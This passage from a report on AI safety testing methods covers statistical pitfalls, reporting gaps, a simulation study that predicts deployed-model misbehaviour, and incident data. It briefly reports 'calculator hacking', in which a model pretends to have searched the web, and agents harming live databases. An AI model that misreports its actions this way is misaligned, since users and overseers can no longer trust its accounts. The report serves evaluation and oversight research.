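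They also repeated 15 of the tests 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna to check whether results from a few runs would hold up. The repeats produced harm in every test that had produced it before and in none of the others. But these 15 were the tests that the paper discusses by name, so results from the remaining tests may be less stable.

### Bad luck in the worst score

The worst-case rule is also biased. Suppose a system has a true failure rate of 20% in each of eight configurations, and the evaluator runs each one 50 times. The worst observed failure rate will average about 28% by chance. With only two configurations, it would average about 23%. A developer that tested more configurations would therefore appear to have a less safe system than a rival whose system was equally safe. The same bias made the best of ten prompts look better than it was.

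The reported rate should come only from new runs of the worst configuration, just as it should after a screen. If a difference between two configurations matters to the decision, both need new runs.

Evaluators can also bias a result by choosing how to analyse it after seeing the data. In Starace's study, Claude Opus 4.7's scores differed between scaffolds by either 14 or 28 points, depending on how one counts attempts lost to a software error. Before testing, evaluators should commit in writing to how they will treat such attempts, and to the configurations, the number of runs, the grader, the rule for combining results and the result that would change the decision. They can still investigate a surprising result, but should report the analysis as unplanned and confirm the result with new runs.

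### What zero failures can show

When a test finds no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of runs. Zero failures in 300 runs therefore suggest a true rate below about 1%.

An upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the configuration tested and to similar tasks. If an evaluator divides 300 runs equally among ten configurations and sees no failures, the average failure rate across the ten is below about 1%. But each configuration had only 30 runs, so any one configuration could be failing nearly 10% of the time. The average might be enough to support a claim about ordinary use, but not one about misuse.

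Some of the tests by Wang and colleagues show that a clean result can be correct for one setup but a poor guide to slightly different ones. In 51 of them, none of the five models caused harm, which put the upper limit on the failure rate at between 11% and 20%. When the researchers investigated, 23 of these tests produced harm with older or weaker models, and another 16 did so after changes consistent with the original accident report. In three cases, the agent only needed more turns to reach the harmful step.

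### What reports leave out

Readers can apply these checks only if they know how the evaluator ran the tests. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined the full text of 4,766 academic papers that tested language models, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They looked for details that a reader would need to identify the configuration:

| Detail | Share of papers that reported it, where it applied |
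|---|---|
| How the model was prompted | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

The last figure is 36 of the 3,052 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could tell which settings applied. The share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. The standard is strict, since a paper that leaves out a single setting doesn't count. An AI model extracted the details, and the sample consists of academic papers rather than developers' safety reports. Still, few readers of these papers could reconstruct the test. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested.

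*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that reports on agents rarely describe the scaffold, though it doesn't count how many do. It proposes a "harness card" with seven headings, including tools, context handling, retry rules and permissions. It also says that anyone comparing models should test at least two models in at least two scaffolds. Four combinations are enough to show that a ranking can reverse, but not how often it would in other scaffolds.

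Safety tests in several configurations need a fuller record. A useful report would state:

1. The claim, the result that would refute it, and the rule for combining configurations.
2. Each configuration in full, including the model version, provider, test date, scaffold, prompts, tools, token limit, safeguards, environment and grader.
3. Which parts the configurations had in common, since these can cause shared blind spots.
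4. Every configuration that the evaluator tried, including abandoned ones, with the reason for dropping them.
5. The number of runs, failures and lost attempts in each configuration, with a range of uncertainty.
6. Which configurations found each failure, so that readers can see the overlap.
7. Which analyses the evaluator planned in advance.
8. The results of confirmation runs, separate from the runs that raised the alarm.
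9. How many transcripts people read, including transcripts of runs that passed.
10. The risks and uses that the tests didn't cover.

The checklist for developers of safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also includes the last item, an acknowledgment that a pass doesn't guarantee safety against untested risks. Developers will have good reasons to keep some prompts and attack methods private, but they can still publish the number of runs and failures and show the private material to a regulator or outside evaluator.

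### Do tests predict failures in use?

No published study appears to link failures in use to the configurations developers tested before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap between pre-deployment test results and real-world performance, but nobody has measured how far testing a second configuration would narrow it.

The closest study comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to predict how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT:

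1. They took real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gave a predicted rate for each.
4. After the release, the same checker measured the rates in real conversations.

When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, cover only banned content, such as sexual material. For those kinds of misbehaviour alone, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues had preregistered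 a prediction that it would do better, and they reported that this prediction failed.

The study's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation again on conversations from its own release. The largest errors remained, so the main cause was a mismatch between the simulation and the live product, not the use of older conversations. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. This is good evidence that details of a test configuration can make a prediction much less accurate, though the study didn't compare scaffolds.

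The study also used the same checker before and after release, so if the checker can't detect a certain kind of deception, the two rates could agree perfectly and both be wrong. Another weakness, which Williams and colleagues point out, is that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

Tests of Claude Code missed a problem because their configuration differed from the product's. In spring 2026, three changes to the coding agent, including a lower default reasoning effort and an instruction to write less, made its work worse. Anthropic explained that each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first, neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use of the agent reproduced the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different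 builds from customers, one fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

A drop of three percentage points is hard to detect. An evaluator would need about 2,900 separate runs of each version to have a four in five chance of distinguishing an 80% success rate from 77%. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public builds, to test every change to the standing instructions more broadly, and to release changes gradually. The failures concerned quality, not safety, but the same tests could have missed a safety fault that affected only idle sessions.

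Incident reports also suggest that researchers have not concentrated on the failures that cause most of the reported harm. Wang and colleagues examined 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and 76 used prompt injection. Among 72 incidents that had caused harm, only two involved prompt injection. In 62 there was no attacker, and the agent had typically overlooked an ordinary hazard, such as a live database in a test project.

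Those numbers don't measure how common each kind of failure is, because people report some accidents and not others. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects such reports, notes that NASA gives the same warning about its voluntary aviation reports. But incidents can reveal gaps in a set of tests, and evaluators can turn them into new tests. Running all the rebuilt accidents on another model costs between $0.54 and $47. When Wang and colleagues ran 63 of them on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15–35% for the five earlier models on the same tests. Now that the tests are public, a developer could train a model to pass them without making it more careful elsewhere.

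To learn whether testing a second configuration would have prevented an incident, researchers would need to know what the developer tested and exactly how the failed system was set up. They could then rebuild the incident in each tested configuration and see which reproduced it. Outsiders can rarely do this alone, because incident reports seldom include even the agent's standing instructions.
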